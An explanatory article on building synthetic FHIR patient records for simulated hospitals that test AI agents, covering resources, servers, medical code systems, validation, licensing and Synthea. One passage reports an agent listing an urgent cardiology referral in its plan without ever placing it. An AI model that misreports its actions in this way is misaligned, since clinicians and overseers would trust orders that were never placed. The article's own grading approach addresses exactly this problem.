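# Synthetic Patient Records in FHIR Format for Simulated Hospitals: Codes, Realism and Limits

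## What is a simulated hospital made of?

An electronic health record is the file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient in its computer system. It contains the patient's identity, visits, diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory results, along with notes by doctors and nurses. Companies and research groups now build AI agents (language models that can call software tools) to search these files and place orders in them. A mistake in a live system could affect a patient, so developers first test agents in a simulated hospital, which consists of a server loaded with patient records and the tools, permissions and tasks needed for the test. The patients are often invented.

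Such servers commonly follow Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire"), a standard for storing and exchanging health records. HL7, an international standards body, publishes the standard, and large vendors of hospital software support it. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) used Release 4 (R4, from 2019) for its simulated hospital so that an agent's requests would closely mirror those in a working hospital.

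### One patient, six resources

FHIR splits a chart into resources, which are typed data objects. Take an invented patient, Ruth Calder, aged 58, who has type 2 diabetes and a prescription for metformin, a common first drug for that disease. Her doctor follows her HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. A very small chart for her could look like this:

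| Resource | Content | Refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Patient/1001 | Ruth Calder, born 2 April 1965 | nothing |
| Encounter/2001 | Clinic visit on 6 September 2022, status "finished" | Patient/1001 |
| Condition/3001 | Type 2 diabetes | Patient/1001, Encounter/2001 |
| MedicationRequest/4001 | Metformin, 500 mg twice a day, status "active" | Patient/1001, Encounter/2001, Condition/3001 |
| Observation/5001 | HbA1c 7.9%, 6 September 2022, status "final" | Patient/1001, Encounter/2001 |
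| Observation/5002 | HbA1c 5.4%, 20 June 2023, status "entered-in-error" | Patient/1001 |

Each resource is a short structured text, usually in the JSON format. Slightly shortened, the first HbA1c result reads:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "id": "5001",
  "status": "final",
  "code": {"coding": [{"code": "4548-4", "display": "Hemoglobin A1c"}]},
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/1001"},
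  "encounter": {"reference": "Encounter/2001"},
  "effectiveDateTime": "2022-09-06",
  "valueQuantity": {"value": 7.9, "unit": "%"}
}
```

The number 4548-4 comes from LOINC, a published list of codes for laboratory tests and other measurements. The two "reference" lines point from the result to the patient and to the visit. Software can follow them like links between web pages, which joins the separate objects into a chart.

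Many of these links are optional. In HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, an order must have a status, an intent (a proposal, a plan, an actual order and so on), a medication and a subject. It can omit the visit and the reason for the prescription. Ruth's metformin order would still be valid without its link to her diabetes, but an agent would then have to work out why it was prescribed.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital using five years of records from 100 Stanford patients. The records contain 785,207 resources, almost 8,000 per patient, so an agent has to search a chart because it can't read the whole thing from top to bottom.

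### The Bundle and the server

Systems send several FHIR resources together in a Bundle, which HL7 defines as a container for a collection of resources. Every Bundle has a type. A "transaction" Bundle holds changes for a server to make together, and is one way to load Ruth's whole chart in one step. A "searchset" Bundle holds search results.

The server is the program that stores the resources and answers requests for them over the web's ordinary protocol, HTTP. Both the MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench teams used HAPI FHIR, a free, open-source one. Three operations do most of the work in an agent test:

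- **Read.** `GET /Patient/1001` returns that one resource. If the id is unknown, the server answers with error 404.
- **Search.** `GET /Observation?patient=1001&code=4548-4` returns a searchset Bundle with every matching resource. The server may split a long result into pages.
- **Create.** `POST /ServiceRequest`, with a new resource attached, asks the server to store it. (A ServiceRequest is an order for a test or a referral.) The server ignores any id that the sender supplies, assigns its own, and answers "201 Created" with the address of the new resource.

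HL7 also specifies how servers report errors. A server returns error 400 for a malformed resource and error 422 for one that breaks its business rules. A search that finds nothing succeeds and returns an empty Bundle, so an agent that searched with the wrong code receives the same reply as one whose patient never had the test.

FHIR also has operations for changing and deleting resources, but a test designer can withhold them from the agent. Liu and colleagues gave their agents fourteen tools: nine for searching, four for creating resources (medication orders, service requests, appointments and messages) and one for writing a file. In a set-up like this, the tools largely determine the agent's permissions, since an agent without a delete tool has no ordinary way to delete anything. A production server would add logins and access rules. The MedAgentBench server has no security layer, so its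 developers warn against using it in production.

### From task text to a new order

One of the task types that Jiang and colleagues wrote fits Ruth well. The agent must find the patient's last HbA1c value and its date, then order a new test if that result is more than a year old. The context gives the current date as 13 November 2023 and includes the LOINC code. On a server that carries out the agent's requests, a correct run would go as follows.

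1. The harness, meaning the program that runs the test, sends the task text to the model along with a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call, and the harness forwards it to the server as `GET /Observation?patient=1001&code=4548-4`.
3. The server returns a searchset Bundle containing Observation/5001 and Observation/5002. The harness adds this JSON to the conversation, so that the model has it in view at its next turn.
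4. The agent sets aside the June 2023 result because of its status. That leaves 7.9%, from 6 September 2022, which is fourteen months old. Ruth needs a new test.
5. The agent posts a ServiceRequest with the status "active", the intent "order", the code 4548-4 and a reference to Patient/1001. The server stores it as, say, ServiceRequest/6001.
6. The agent gives its final answer: 7.9%, recorded on 6 September 2022, new test ordered.

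Harnesses limit this loop, and those limits affect what is being tested. Jiang and colleagues stop an agent after eight rounds, while Liu and colleagues allow a hundred. The PhysicianBench harness also truncates any server reply at 10,000 characters and adds a hint to narrow the search. That would never matter with Ruth's chart, but with 8,000 resources, a broad search can cause the decisive result to be cut off.

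A grader then compares the agent's work with the ground truth, the reference answer for the task. It can easily check whether the final message gives 7.9% and the right date. Checking the order takes more care, because an agent can report an order it never placed. In a sample run that Liu and colleagues print in full, Claude Opus 4.6 named an urgent cardiology referral in its written plan but never created the ServiceRequest. Their code graders therefore ignore the agent's account of its actions and query the server after the run. For Ruth, such a grader would search for ServiceRequests that refer to Patient/1001, keep those dated after the task started, and check their code and status. A careful grader would also look for orders that nobody requested.

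This kind of inspection works only if the server carried out the agent's requests, and in MedAgentBench the server never receives the requests that would change its records. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, so Jiang and colleagues forward only GET requests to avoid restarting it for each task. When an agent sends a POST, the harness checks that the text parses as JSON, reports success to the agent, and leaves the server untouched. The grader later examines the text of the request. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the server held no ServiceRequests after their agents had issued 189 of them over 1,000 runs. When the researchers sent the agents' requests directly to the server, it rejected orders to one of the addresses the agents had used, although the harness had reported those orders as successes.

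Liu and colleagues instead start a fresh copy of the server for every task and discard it after grading. This takes more computing, but it means an order from one run can't leak into the next.

### Status fields, and how agents misread them

Step 4 depended on a single field. An agent that sorted Ruth's results by date and took the newest would have reported 5.4%, which is in the normal range, and ordered nothing. Both the answer and the decision not to order would have been wrong, even though the search had no errors.

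HL7's *ObservationStatus* (2019) defines "entered-in-error" as the code for a result that someone released and later withdrew, a record that "should never have existed". Observation/5002 has this code, perhaps because the laboratory mixed up two samples. It carries no valid information about Ruth's blood sugar, so it doesn't count as a low or negative result. Other codes in the list need similar care. "Cancelled" means that nobody started or finished the measurement, "registered" means that no result is available yet, and "preliminary" means that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

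FHIR marks status as a modifier element, meaning it changes the meaning of the rest of the resource. IHE, which writes guidance on applying health data standards, therefore advises that decision-support software take a medication order's status into account before using the order.

A medication order can also be misread, even when its status is correct. Ruth's MedicationRequest is evidence only that a clinician asked for metformin. FHIR uses separate resources for what may follow: MedicationDispense when a pharmacy supplies the drug, MedicationAdministration when the patient takes it or someone gives it to her, and MedicationStatement when the patient or a clinician reports that she takes it. Ruth's chart contains none of these, so if a task asks whether she took metformin last month, the right answer is that the chart does not settle it. Oracle, which sells hospital record systems, says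 in its developer documentation that the system may have no information on whether a patient ever filled or took a prescription. A MedicationRequest can even be an instruction *not* to give the drug, if its doNotPerform field is set to true.

Ruth's clinic visit is an Encounter in FHIR R4, and because it has ended, its status is "finished". HL7's *EncounterStatus* (2019) lists nine codes, and "completed" is not one of them, although it is a valid status for a MedicationRequest. An agent that filters visits by "completed" will therefore find none, even if the patient has had many. Agents may confuse the two terms because HL7 describes encounters in a later version of FHIR as moving from planned through in-progress to completed, and a language model has probably seen text about both versions.

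*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists all three of these misreadings as reasons why correct retrieval does not guarantee correct interpretation. It scores retrieval and interpretation separately, which seems right because an agent that never found Ruth's visit needs a different fix from one that found it and misread it.

### Three kinds of patient data

Nothing in the server or the tools depends on where the patients came from. There are three main sources.

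**Fully synthetic records** describe people who never existed. Ruth's record is one example, written by hand. To produce many records, developers use software such as Synthea, which simulates a patient's life and exports the resulting chart in FHIR. Cuturrufo and colleagues based their main test on 225 Synthea patients.

**De-identified real records** come from actual patients, with identifying details removed. Jiang and colleagues drew theirs from a Stanford research database with names, addresses and record numbers already removed and each patient's dates shifted. They then added made-up names, phone numbers and addresses.

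**Perturbed real records** start from the same sort of material, but their clinical content is also altered. Liu and colleagues shifted laboratory values by small random amounts, removed some diagnoses and medications, added plausible but irrelevant ones, and used a language model inside a secure system to rewrite the clinical notes. Physicians then checked that each task still made medical sense.

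All three kinds of record have fake names, so a fake name is little help in telling them apart. They differ in how much of the medical history happened to a real person. The distinctions are not always clear. For a second test, Cuturrufo and colleagues edited the charts of 74 de-identified hospital patients to create the situations they wanted, which puts those charts in the perturbed group.

The obvious reason to prefer synthetic records is privacy. Developers can publish them, and other teams can repeat the test, without exposing any patient. *PySynthea* (2026), which describes a Python framework for generating such data, notes that typical users value freedom from regulatory constraints over absolute statistical fidelity. Privacy matters even more in agent tests, because they copy the chart into other places. Every search result goes to the model, so the data leaves the hospital if an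 outside company hosts the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues studied only small models that a hospital could run on its own machines, which is the remaining option when patient data cannot go to a hosted service. The results also stay in the transcript, which researchers must keep so that the agent's behaviour can be audited. Because Ruth is synthetic, none of these copies exposes a real patient.

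The other reason is that the ground truth is known, because someone constructed it. This helps when a question asks about something the chart doesn't record, but not with simple lookups. A program can find the last HbA1c value in a real chart just as well as in Ruth's. Suppose a tester deletes Condition/3001 to find out whether an agent can infer diabetes from the metformin and the 7.9%. The tester still knows the right answer, because Ruth was created with diabetes. For a real patient with the same gap, someone would have to judge whether the patient had diabetes. Liu and colleagues worked from real cases and needed eleven physicians to review their 100 tasks. Each review took about 20 minutes, and the average task needed at least two rounds.

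Constructing records also lets a tester change one fact and keep the rest the same. Cuturrufo and colleagues switch a vaccination record's status from "completed" to "not-done" while keeping its id, date and visit, which reverses the correct answer to the same question. But the new answer comes from a rule that the researchers wrote, and clinicians may read the chart differently. When two reviewers independently labelled 24 of these cases, one agreed with the reference answer on all 24 and the other on 22. In the other two, the reference answer was that the chart refuted the claim, but the reviewer thought the evidence was insufficient.

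## How do codes give a record its meaning?

An agent can find Ruth Calder's HbA1c results by searching for 4548-4 because the task text and the record use the same code for the test. With names alone, it would have to guess which name the record uses. One laboratory writes "HbA1c", another "A1C" or "glycated haemoglobin", and a text search for one of these misses the others.

The code isn't quite enough by itself, since two lists could use the same string for different things. FHIR therefore pairs every code with a system, a web address that identifies the list. HL7's *Using Codes in Resources* adds two more elements to the pattern, a version and a display text. With its system included, the coded part of Ruth's first result reads:

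```json
"code": {
  "coding": [{
    "code": "4548-4",
    "display": "Hemoglobin A1c",
    "system": "http://loinc.org"
  }]
}
```

Software compares the system and the code, and the display text is for human readers. A search can include both the system and the code, as in `code=http://loinc.org|4548-4`. If it gives only the code, the server matches that code in any system.

The "coding" field is a list, so one concept can have codes from several systems. A "text" field beside it can hold the clinician's own words. Simple fields such as "status" hold only a code, because the FHIR specification fixes which system the code comes from.

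### Tests and units: LOINC and UCUM

The Regenstrief Institute, a research organisation in Indianapolis, publishes LOINC. It covers laboratory tests, and also things that people measure or observe directly on a patient. (HL7's sample LOINC code, 55423-8, is a pedometer's step count.) According to the National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies*, the goal is a different code for every observation with a clinically different meaning. Six parts distinguish one observation from another. Find-A-Code's *Hemoglobin A1c/Hemoglobin.total in Blood 4548-4*, a page on a commercial lookup site, splits Ruth's test like this:

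| Part | Value for 4548-4 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Hemoglobin A1c/Hemoglobin.total | HbA1c as a share of all haemoglobin |
| Property | MFr | Mass fraction |
| Time | Pt | At one point in time |
| System | Bld | Whole blood |
| Scale | Qn | A number |
| Method | (empty) | Any method |

A change in one part of a LOINC name usually means a different code. The LOINC users' guide lists separate terms for sodium in serum or plasma, in a single urine sample, and in urine collected over 24 hours, and a doctor would interpret the three numbers very differently.

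The method part of a code can make an agent miss results. LOINC has another HbA1c code for results from high-performance liquid chromatography, a laboratory technique, but recommends against using it because laboratories in the US and many other countries have standardised on 4548-4. If the developers of a synthetic dataset used the chromatography code anyway, their records would be valid, but an agent that searched for 4548-4 would get an empty Bundle.

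The digits before the hyphen have no internal structure. The digit after it is a check digit, which helps catch copying errors. To compute it for 4548, you double every second digit, starting with the last (8 becomes 16 and 5 becomes 10), add up all the digits (1+6+4+1+0+4 = 16), and find the number that brings the total to the next multiple of ten, which is 4. For 4584, with two digits swapped, the total is 21 and the check digit would be 9, so software can reject 4584-4 without looking it up.

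Ruth's 7.9 also needs a unit. FHIR uses the Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), a system for writing units so that software can compare and convert them:

```json
"valueQuantity": {
  "value": 7.9,
  "unit": "%",
  "system": "http://unitsofmeasure.org",
  "code": "%"
}
```

Here "unit" holds the text people read and "code" holds the UCUM code. UCUM builds most units from prefixes and basic symbols, so `mg/dL` and `mmol/mol` don't need their own entries. Case matters, so `mg` is a milligram but `Mg` is a megagram, or one tonne.

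### Diagnoses: SNOMED CT and ICD-10-CM

SNOMED CT is far broader than LOINC. It covers diseases, symptoms, procedures, body structures, organisms and substances. Its January 2020 release had more than 350,000 concepts. SNOMED International, a non-profit in London, maintains it.

SNOMED CT's concepts form a hierarchy of "is a" links. Find-A-Code's *44054006 diabetes mellitus type 2* gives one path down to Ruth's diagnosis: clinical finding, disease, disorder of body system, disorder of endocrine system, diabetes mellitus (73211009), type 2 diabetes (44054006). A concept can have several parents. For example, infectious pneumonia is both a pneumonia and an infectious disease.

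The hierarchy lets a program search for a general concept and find records with more specific codes. An ordinary search for Conditions with the code 73211009 would miss Ruth, because her record has the more specific code. FHIR defines a search modifier, `code:below`, that matches a concept and everything beneath it. This works only if the server supports the modifier and has access to SNOMED CT's hierarchy.

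SNOMED CT codes also end in a check digit, such as the final 6 in 44054006. The method is more elaborate than LOINC's and catches every single-digit error and every swap of two neighbouring digits. Clinicians can combine several concepts into an expression when no ready-made concept exists. HL7's example, `128045006:{363698007=56459004}`, combines cellulitis, a skin infection, with the foot. FHIR treats the whole string as one code, so a search for the exact cellulitis code would not match it.

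ICD-10-CM is the American version of the World Health Organization's disease classification. US hospitals use it mainly for billing and statistics. Its codes get longer as they get more specific. E11 is type 2 diabetes, E11.2 is type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, and E11.21 is type 2 diabetes with diabetic nephropathy. According to the code-lookup service AutoICD API, a hospital can't bill for plain E11 and needs one of the longer codes. B.well Connected Health's *HD Type 2 Diabetes ICD10* (2022), a value set for type 2 diabetes, contains 206 of these codes.

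Ruth's diagnosis can have both kinds of code:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Condition",
  "id": "3001",
  "code": {
    "coding": [
      {"system": "http://snomed.info/sct",
       "code": "44054006",
       "display": "Type 2 diabetes mellitus"},
      {"system": "http://hl7.org/fhir/sid/icd-10-cm",
       "code": "E11.9",
       "display": "Type 2 diabetes mellitus without complications"}
    ],
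    "text": "Type 2 diabetes"
  },
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/1001"}
}
```

The two codings differ in meaning, since E11.9 says that Ruth has no complications and 44054006 leaves that open. The difference comes from the standard mapping. Nictiz's *diabetes mellitus type 2*, an entry in the Dutch national terminology browser, maps 44054006 to E11.9 in the international ICD-10 with the advice "always". A dataset builder who follows such a map will therefore record that a patient has no complications when nobody has checked. If a task then asks whether Ruth has diabetic kidney disease, an agent will find a coded "no" if it relies on E11.9 but no answer if it relies on 44054006. The tester should decide in advance which result the ground truth treats as correct.

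### Drugs: RxNorm

The US National Library of Medicine produces RxNorm, a naming system for prescription drugs and many over-the-counter ones sold in the United States. Pharmacies and software companies write the same drug's name in different ways. According to the *RxNorm Overview*, library staff group the names that mean the same thing, give each group one number, and write a standard name made of ingredient, strength and dose form. RxNorm does not cover dietary supplements, medical devices or contrast agents, so a synthetic chart with vitamin supplements or crutches needs another code system for them.

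RxNorm has codes at several levels of detail:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Ingredient | Metformin |
| Ingredient and strength | Metformin hydrochloride 500 MG |
| Ingredient and dose form | Metformin Oral Tablet |
| Clinical drug | Metformin hydrochloride 500 MG Oral Tablet (861007) |
| Branded drug | Metformin hydrochloride 500 MG Oral Tablet [Glucophage] |
| Pack | 11 varenicline 0.5 MG tablets and 42 varenicline 1 MG tablets |

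The pack in the last row is a course of a drug that helps people stop smoking, with a lower dose at the start. RxNorm uses the pack level only for products like this, which combine several drugs or strengths. An ordinary bottle of metformin has a National Drug Code (NDC) instead, which identifies one company's product in one package size. A draft guide from HL7 gives both codes for a metformin order, and Ruth's order can do the same:

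```json
"medicationCodeableConcept": {
  "coding": [
    {"code": "861007",
     "system": "http://www.nlm.nih.gov/research/umls/rxnorm",
     "display": "Metformin hydrochloride 500 MG Oral Tablet"},
    {"code": "62756014202",
     "system": "http://hl7.org/fhir/sid/ndc"}
  ]
}
```

A code's level of detail affects what a search can find. A search for 861007 finds Ruth's metformin order but would miss a patient on 850 mg or extended-release tablets. To check for any metformin order, an agent needs a list of all the relevant codes.

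### Value sets and bindings

Such a list is a value set. One on HL7's package server selects ten metformin products from RxNorm, including code 861007. The code system defines each code, and the value set only selects codes for some purpose. HL7 warns that developers easily miss this difference, because hospital software often keeps one table of tests in which LOINC codes sit beside codes the hospital made up. That table is one value set drawn from two code systems. A value set also has a web address, but that address must never go in a record's "system" field, or other software will look for the code's definition in the wrong place.

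A rule can also define a value set. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, defines a value set for diabetes and related diseases partly by including every ICD-10-CM code under E11.

FHIR uses terminology bindings to attach a value set to almost every coded field. Each binding has one of four strengths, and the base definition of Observation uses all four. HL7's page for Observation gives three of them, and SNOMED International's *Observation binding* gives the fourth, which applies to the interpretation field.

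| Strength | Rule | Observation field |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The code must come from the value set | `status` (final, preliminary and so on) |
| Extensible | The code must come from the value set if any code there fits; if none does, another code or plain text is allowed | `interpretation` (high, low, normal and so on) |
| Preferred | HL7 encourages these codes but does not demand them | `category` (laboratory, vital signs and so on) |
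| Example | The value set only illustrates the kind of code that HL7 had in mind | `code` (which test it was) |

The field that identifies the test, in the last row, has an example binding, the weakest kind, so base FHIR accepts Ruth's result with a LOINC code, a hospital's local code, or just the words "sugar test". HL7 uses example bindings where a field is very broad or where HL7's members could not agree on the codes. Because of licensing, the base standard also gives only example bindings to value sets drawn from SNOMED CT and other code systems with restrictive terms.

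Extensible bindings are the hardest to apply. HL7's *terminologies binding examples* describes a hospital with a local code for severe pneumococcal pneumonia. The bound value set lacks this concept but includes pneumococcal pneumonia (233607000), a more general concept that covers the case. The local code alone is therefore invalid, so the hospital must send 233607000 and may add its own code as a second coding. In a second example, the value set has no counterpart for a family history of colon cancer, so HL7 calls a code from outside the set "most likely valid". HL7 qualifies this because someone still has to judge whether a family history belongs in a field for the patient's own problems.

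### How US Core tightens the standard

HL7 kept the base standard loose so that every country could use it. Countries and projects then write profiles with stricter rules, and US Core is the set of profiles for the United States. HL7's *US Core MedicationRequest Profile*, in version 9.0.0, changes several bindings that affect Ruth's metformin order:

| Field | Base FHIR R4 | US Core |
|---|---|---|
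| Status | Required | Required |
| Medication | Example (SNOMED CT) | Extensible (RxNorm) |
| Reason for the order | Example | Extensible |
| Route (by mouth, by injection) | Example | Extensible |
| Unit of the dose | None | Preferred list of common units; any other unit must still be a UCUM code |

Under the base standard, Ruth's order could use almost any code system for the drug. US Core calls for an RxNorm code if a suitable one exists, and allows the NDC code as an optional addition.

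The word "required" can still mislead. US Core also has a required binding on the order's category (for example, whether the drug is for use in hospital or at home), where the base standard has only an example binding. But the US Core binding applies to an optional part of a list that may also contain other categories, so an order with an unlisted category, or with none, still conforms.

US Core also has rules that don't involve codes. A MedicationRequest that is an order must name the person or organisation that made it. MedicationRequest/4001 refers to Ruth, her visit and her diabetes, but not to a prescriber. It is valid FHIR, but it would fail US Core until someone added a prescriber. So when a team reports that its synthetic records are "valid FHIR", readers need to know which profile the team used.

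### What a terminology server does

A program checking Ruth's E11.9 against a rule such as "every code under E11" needs a list of the codes the rule covers. A terminology server is software that holds copies of the code systems and does such checks for other programs. It may be part of the record server or a separate service.

The server's most basic job is to expand a value set, which means turning the definition into a list of codes. For the CMS rule, the server would go through its copy of ICD-10-CM and return every code below E11, along with the codes that the other parts of the rule select. In FHIR, this request is called `$expand`.

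A second operation, `$validate-code`, checks whether a single code belongs to a value set. For the value set of metformin products, the server returns true for 861007 and false for 198013, RxNorm's code for a naproxen tablet. The server can also check whether a display text is one that the code system gives for that code.

The server can also translate codes. Given 44054006 and a map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, `$translate` returns E11.9. The result is only as accurate as the map, and the server would give no warning that E11.9 adds "without complications" to the diagnosis.

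All of this is useful to a test designer even if the agent can't access it. With an expansion of the metformin value set, for example, a grader can accept an order for any suitable product. A grader that accepts only 861007 would mark an agent wrong for ordering the branded version of the same tablet.

### Four errors and what a validator catches

A validator compares a resource with the FHIR specification and, optionally, with a profile. It can check the resource's structure using its own files, but it needs a terminology server to check most clinical codes. Developers sometimes switch off these terminology checks to save time or to avoid installing the code systems. PatientFlowSynth, for example, validated its records without them.

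If the medication order is marked as following US Core, a validator applying the rules above should treat four errors in Ruth's chart as follows. Validators differ in their settings, so one may give a warning where another gives an error.

| Error | Example | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent code | SNOMED CT 44054007 for her diabetes | Missed | Caught |
| Real code outside the value set | An NDC code for metformin, with no RxNorm code | Missed | Warning |
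| Valid code for the wrong concept | RxNorm 861004 in place of 861007 | Missed | Missed, unless the display text disagrees |
| Right code, impossible value | HbA1c of 63% | Missed | Missed |

The code 44054007 does not exist. It differs from Ruth's real code only in its last digit, so the check digit must be wrong. The system address is correct, and with terminology checks off, the validator has nothing to compare the digits with. When the checks are on, the terminology server looks for the code and doesn't find it. This check matters most for records written by language models, which can invent codes. A short script that recomputes check digits would catch 44054007 without a terminology server, but it would let through about one in ten random strings and couldn't check RxNorm numbers, which have no check digit.

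The NDC code 62756014202 is a real code for metformin tablets, but it is outside US Core's value set. Under US Core it can't be the order's only drug code, because RxNorm has a code for the same drug. The terminology server can detect that the NDC code is outside the value set, but it can't easily determine whether a code inside would have fitted. That takes human judgment, as with the family history of colon cancer, so a warning is sensible. In base FHIR, the order would pass because the binding is only an example.

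Required bindings are easier to enforce, and a validator can enforce some of them even when terminology checks are off. HL7 writes the permitted values for fields such as an Encounter's status into FHIR's XML schema, the file that defines the format, so a validator can reject an Encounter marked "completed" without consulting an outside source.

A code can be valid but stand for the wrong concept. RxNorm 861004 is a 1000 mg metformin tablet. If a generator writes it into Ruth's order in place of 861007, the 500 mg tablet, the code still exists and belongs to the right value set. A validator might flag the order if the display text still reads "500 MG", since that isn't the name of 861004. But a generator that looks up the wrong row in a table will usually copy the wrong name along with the wrong code, so the two will match. The mistake is also hard to spot clinically, because 1000 mg twice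 a day is an ordinary dose. To catch it, a tester would have to compare the order with the history from which the generator produced it.

A record can pass validation with the right code and an impossible value. Laboratories outside the US often report HbA1c in millimoles per mole. Unbound Medicine's *Hemoglobin A1c, blood*, a clinical reference page, gives the normal range as 4.0–5.6%, or 20–38 mmol/mol. Ruth's 7.9% is about 63 mmol/mol. If a script converts the number but leaves the unit unchanged, the record will show 63%, far above anything a working laboratory would report. The validator reports no problem because the test code is known, the number is well formed and the unit is valid in UCUM. A metformin dose of 500 `Mg` also passes, although it means 500 tonnes, because `Mg` is the UCUM code for megagrams. HL7 would prefer one of the common units but doesn't forbid `Mg`.

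LOINC reduces this confusion by giving separate codes to HbA1c results reported in other forms. One code is for results under the international reference method. CISMeF's *Hemoglobin A1c/Hemoglobin.total:MFr.DF:Pt:Bld:Qn:*, from a French terminology catalogue, describes another for decimal fractions such as 0.079. Separate codes help only if the person or program that wrote the record chose the matching one. A profile can also restrict units and values. HL7's vital signs profiles fix the permitted units for measurements such as heart rate, and a project can write its own rule that rejects an HbA1c above, say, 25%. But someone has to write such a rule for each test, and base FHIR has none for HbA1c.

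A validator mostly checks one resource at a time. Suppose Ruth's chart also contained a diagnosis of type 1 diabetes, a hip replacement dated two years before her birth, and ten years of metformin orders without a single kidney test. Each resource could have valid codes and pass US Core. To find the contradictions, someone would have to compare the resources. To notice the missing tests, they would also have to know that doctors monitor kidney function in patients on metformin.

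A record can also fail validation and still make clinical sense. A chart with a local code for severe pneumococcal pneumonia breaks an extensible binding, but any doctor could understand it. Hospitals use many local codes, so a dataset in which every resource passes may be cleaner than real hospital data. Validation is still worth doing because it removes faults that would make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. For example, a search for Ruth's diabetes would return nothing if her record had a mistyped code.

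### Codes change between releases

The publishers revise their code systems often. The National Library of Medicine releases a full RxNorm on the first Monday of most months and adds newly approved drugs every week. It never reuses a standard RxNorm code, but it retires some when two concepts merge. In the library's sample data, for example, 311752 replaces 197991. A validator with a current RxNorm may reject a record that uses the old code, even though the code was correct when the record was written.

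A British example is closer to Ruth's prescription. NHSBSA's *Metformin 500mg tablets*, an entry in the National Health Service's drug dictionary, lists two SNOMED CT codes for the same product. The first, 325278007, ended on 20 July 2023, and a new seventeen-digit code began the next day. If a simulated British hospital's records dated from before the change and its task instructions from after it, an agent would search for the new code and find no metformin.

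LOINC codes are permanent, but their descriptions can change. CISMeF's *Hemoglobin A1c/Hemoglobin.total:MFr:Pt:Bld:Qn:HPLC* reproduces a note from LOINC's editors explaining that they changed the property of the HbA1c codes from mass fraction to substance fraction, then changed it back because they had misunderstood what users wanted. A program that compared full names across releases would have found a difference even though the codes and the test stayed the same.

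A value set defined by a rule changes when its code system changes. The CMS definition doesn't specify a version of ICD-10-CM, so a terminology server uses the latest version it has, and two servers may return different lists. A test designer can prevent this by specifying an exact version, but then the server must have that version. Health Samurai's *conditions_T2DM SCT*, a page on a software company's terminology server, shows a value set for type 2 diabetes that specifies the March 2024 US edition of SNOMED CT. The server can't find that edition, so it returns an error instead of the codes. Optum's *conditions_T2DM* (2023) fails on the same server because the 2023 release of ICD-10-CM is missing.

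Naming exact versions and supplying a server that holds them takes more work, but it is safer for an agent test. With an error message, the tester at least knows that something is wrong. If a list changes silently, the ground truth can differ between two runs, and the agent's performance will appear to have changed.

### Licences

The developers of an open dataset can't always supply that server ready to use, because the code systems have different licence terms. The US government publishes ICD-10-CM free. LOINC is also free but copyrighted, and its licence requires users to send the complete code, including the hyphen and check digit. RxNorm costs nothing, but its full release requires an account and a licence agreement, partly because it contains names from commercial drug databases whose owners may require a further licence. The National Library of Medicine also offers a subset of currently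 prescribable drugs that anyone can download without a licence.

SNOMED CT has the most restrictive licensing of the group. Member countries pay for it on behalf of their users, and people in the United States get it free through the National Library of Medicine. Users outside member countries may need their own licence and may have to pay. The rules for working with records that contain SNOMED CT codes vary by country and use, so developers of an open dataset should check whether their users will need a licence before they publish. Copying the whole of SNOMED CT into a public download is more clearly a problem, because it would give the code system to people who have no licence for it.

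An open simulated hospital may therefore include Ruth's code, 44054006, but not the hierarchy that places it under diabetes mellitus. Each team has to obtain SNOMED CT and load it into a terminology server. If a team skips this step, it can validate the records only with SNOMED CT checks turned off, and its server can't run a `code:below` search for patients with diabetes. An agent that relies on such searches would do worse in that team's copy of the hospital than in a copy with SNOMED CT loaded, even though the patient records are identical.

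## How does Synthea produce a patient?

Synthea is the open-source program that produced the 225 synthetic patients in the main PatientFlowSynth test. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started and maintains it. A simulation first builds a patient's whole history, and an exporter then translates it into FHIR or another format. Rane explains in *Medblocks × HiGHmed* (2026) that the simulation does not use FHIR, so developers can change either stage without rewriting the other.

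### From census tables to a weekly clock

According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, Synthea randomly creates people whose race, sex and age fit US census figures for a region. The default region is Massachusetts, but the user can choose another state or a single city. MITRE's *Running Synthea* explains that a request for 100 patients produces 100 living ones. Some simulated people die before the present day, so the total may be higher.

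Synthea simulates every patient from birth, even if the tester only wants patients in their sixties, and continues until the patient dies or the simulation reaches the current date. The simulation moves forward in steps, which last seven days by default, according to Synthea's *Generic Module Framework*. Someone of Ruth's age would go through about 3,000 steps. At each step, the program checks every module that applies to the patient. A module is a file that describes one disease or one kind of care, and how a patient moves through it.

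### States and transitions

Each module is a state machine. The patient is always in one of its states, and a rule attached to that state determines which comes next. Some states only control timing, while others change the patient's health or add to the chart. These six do most of the work:

| State | Effect |
|---|---|
| Delay | Holds the patient for a fixed time or a random one |
| Guard | Holds the patient until a condition is true, such as being at least 40 |
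| ConditionOnset | Gives the patient a disease |
| Encounter | Opens a visit, either immediately or at the next routine check-up |
| Observation | Records a measurement during a visit |
| MedicationOrder | Prescribes a drug during a visit |

A delay can end in the middle of a week. At the next step, the program sets its clock back to the moment the delay ended and dates the following events from there, so events in the chart aren't all exactly seven days apart.

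Transitions are the rules for leaving a state. A direct transition always leads to the same next state. A distributed transition picks one of several states at random, using weights the author sets. A conditional transition chooses by a logical test, such as whether the patient is male, and an author can combine such tests with random weights. A conditional transition runs its test once and the patient moves on, but a Guard repeats its test at every step, and some patients wait at a Guard until they die.

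Synthea also keeps a patient's actual condition separate from their medical record. A VitalSign state sets the patient's actual blood pressure, and only an Observation state writes it into the record. A simulated patient can therefore have high blood pressure, and a heart attack caused by it, even if no one has measured their blood pressure.

### A small diabetes module

Here is an invented module, far simpler than anything in Synthea's own library:

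| State | Type | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | The module starts | Age_40 |
| Age_40 | Guard | Wait until the patient is 40 | Wait_One_Year |
| Wait_One_Year | Delay | Wait exactly one year | Diabetes (1%) or Wait_One_Year again (99%) |
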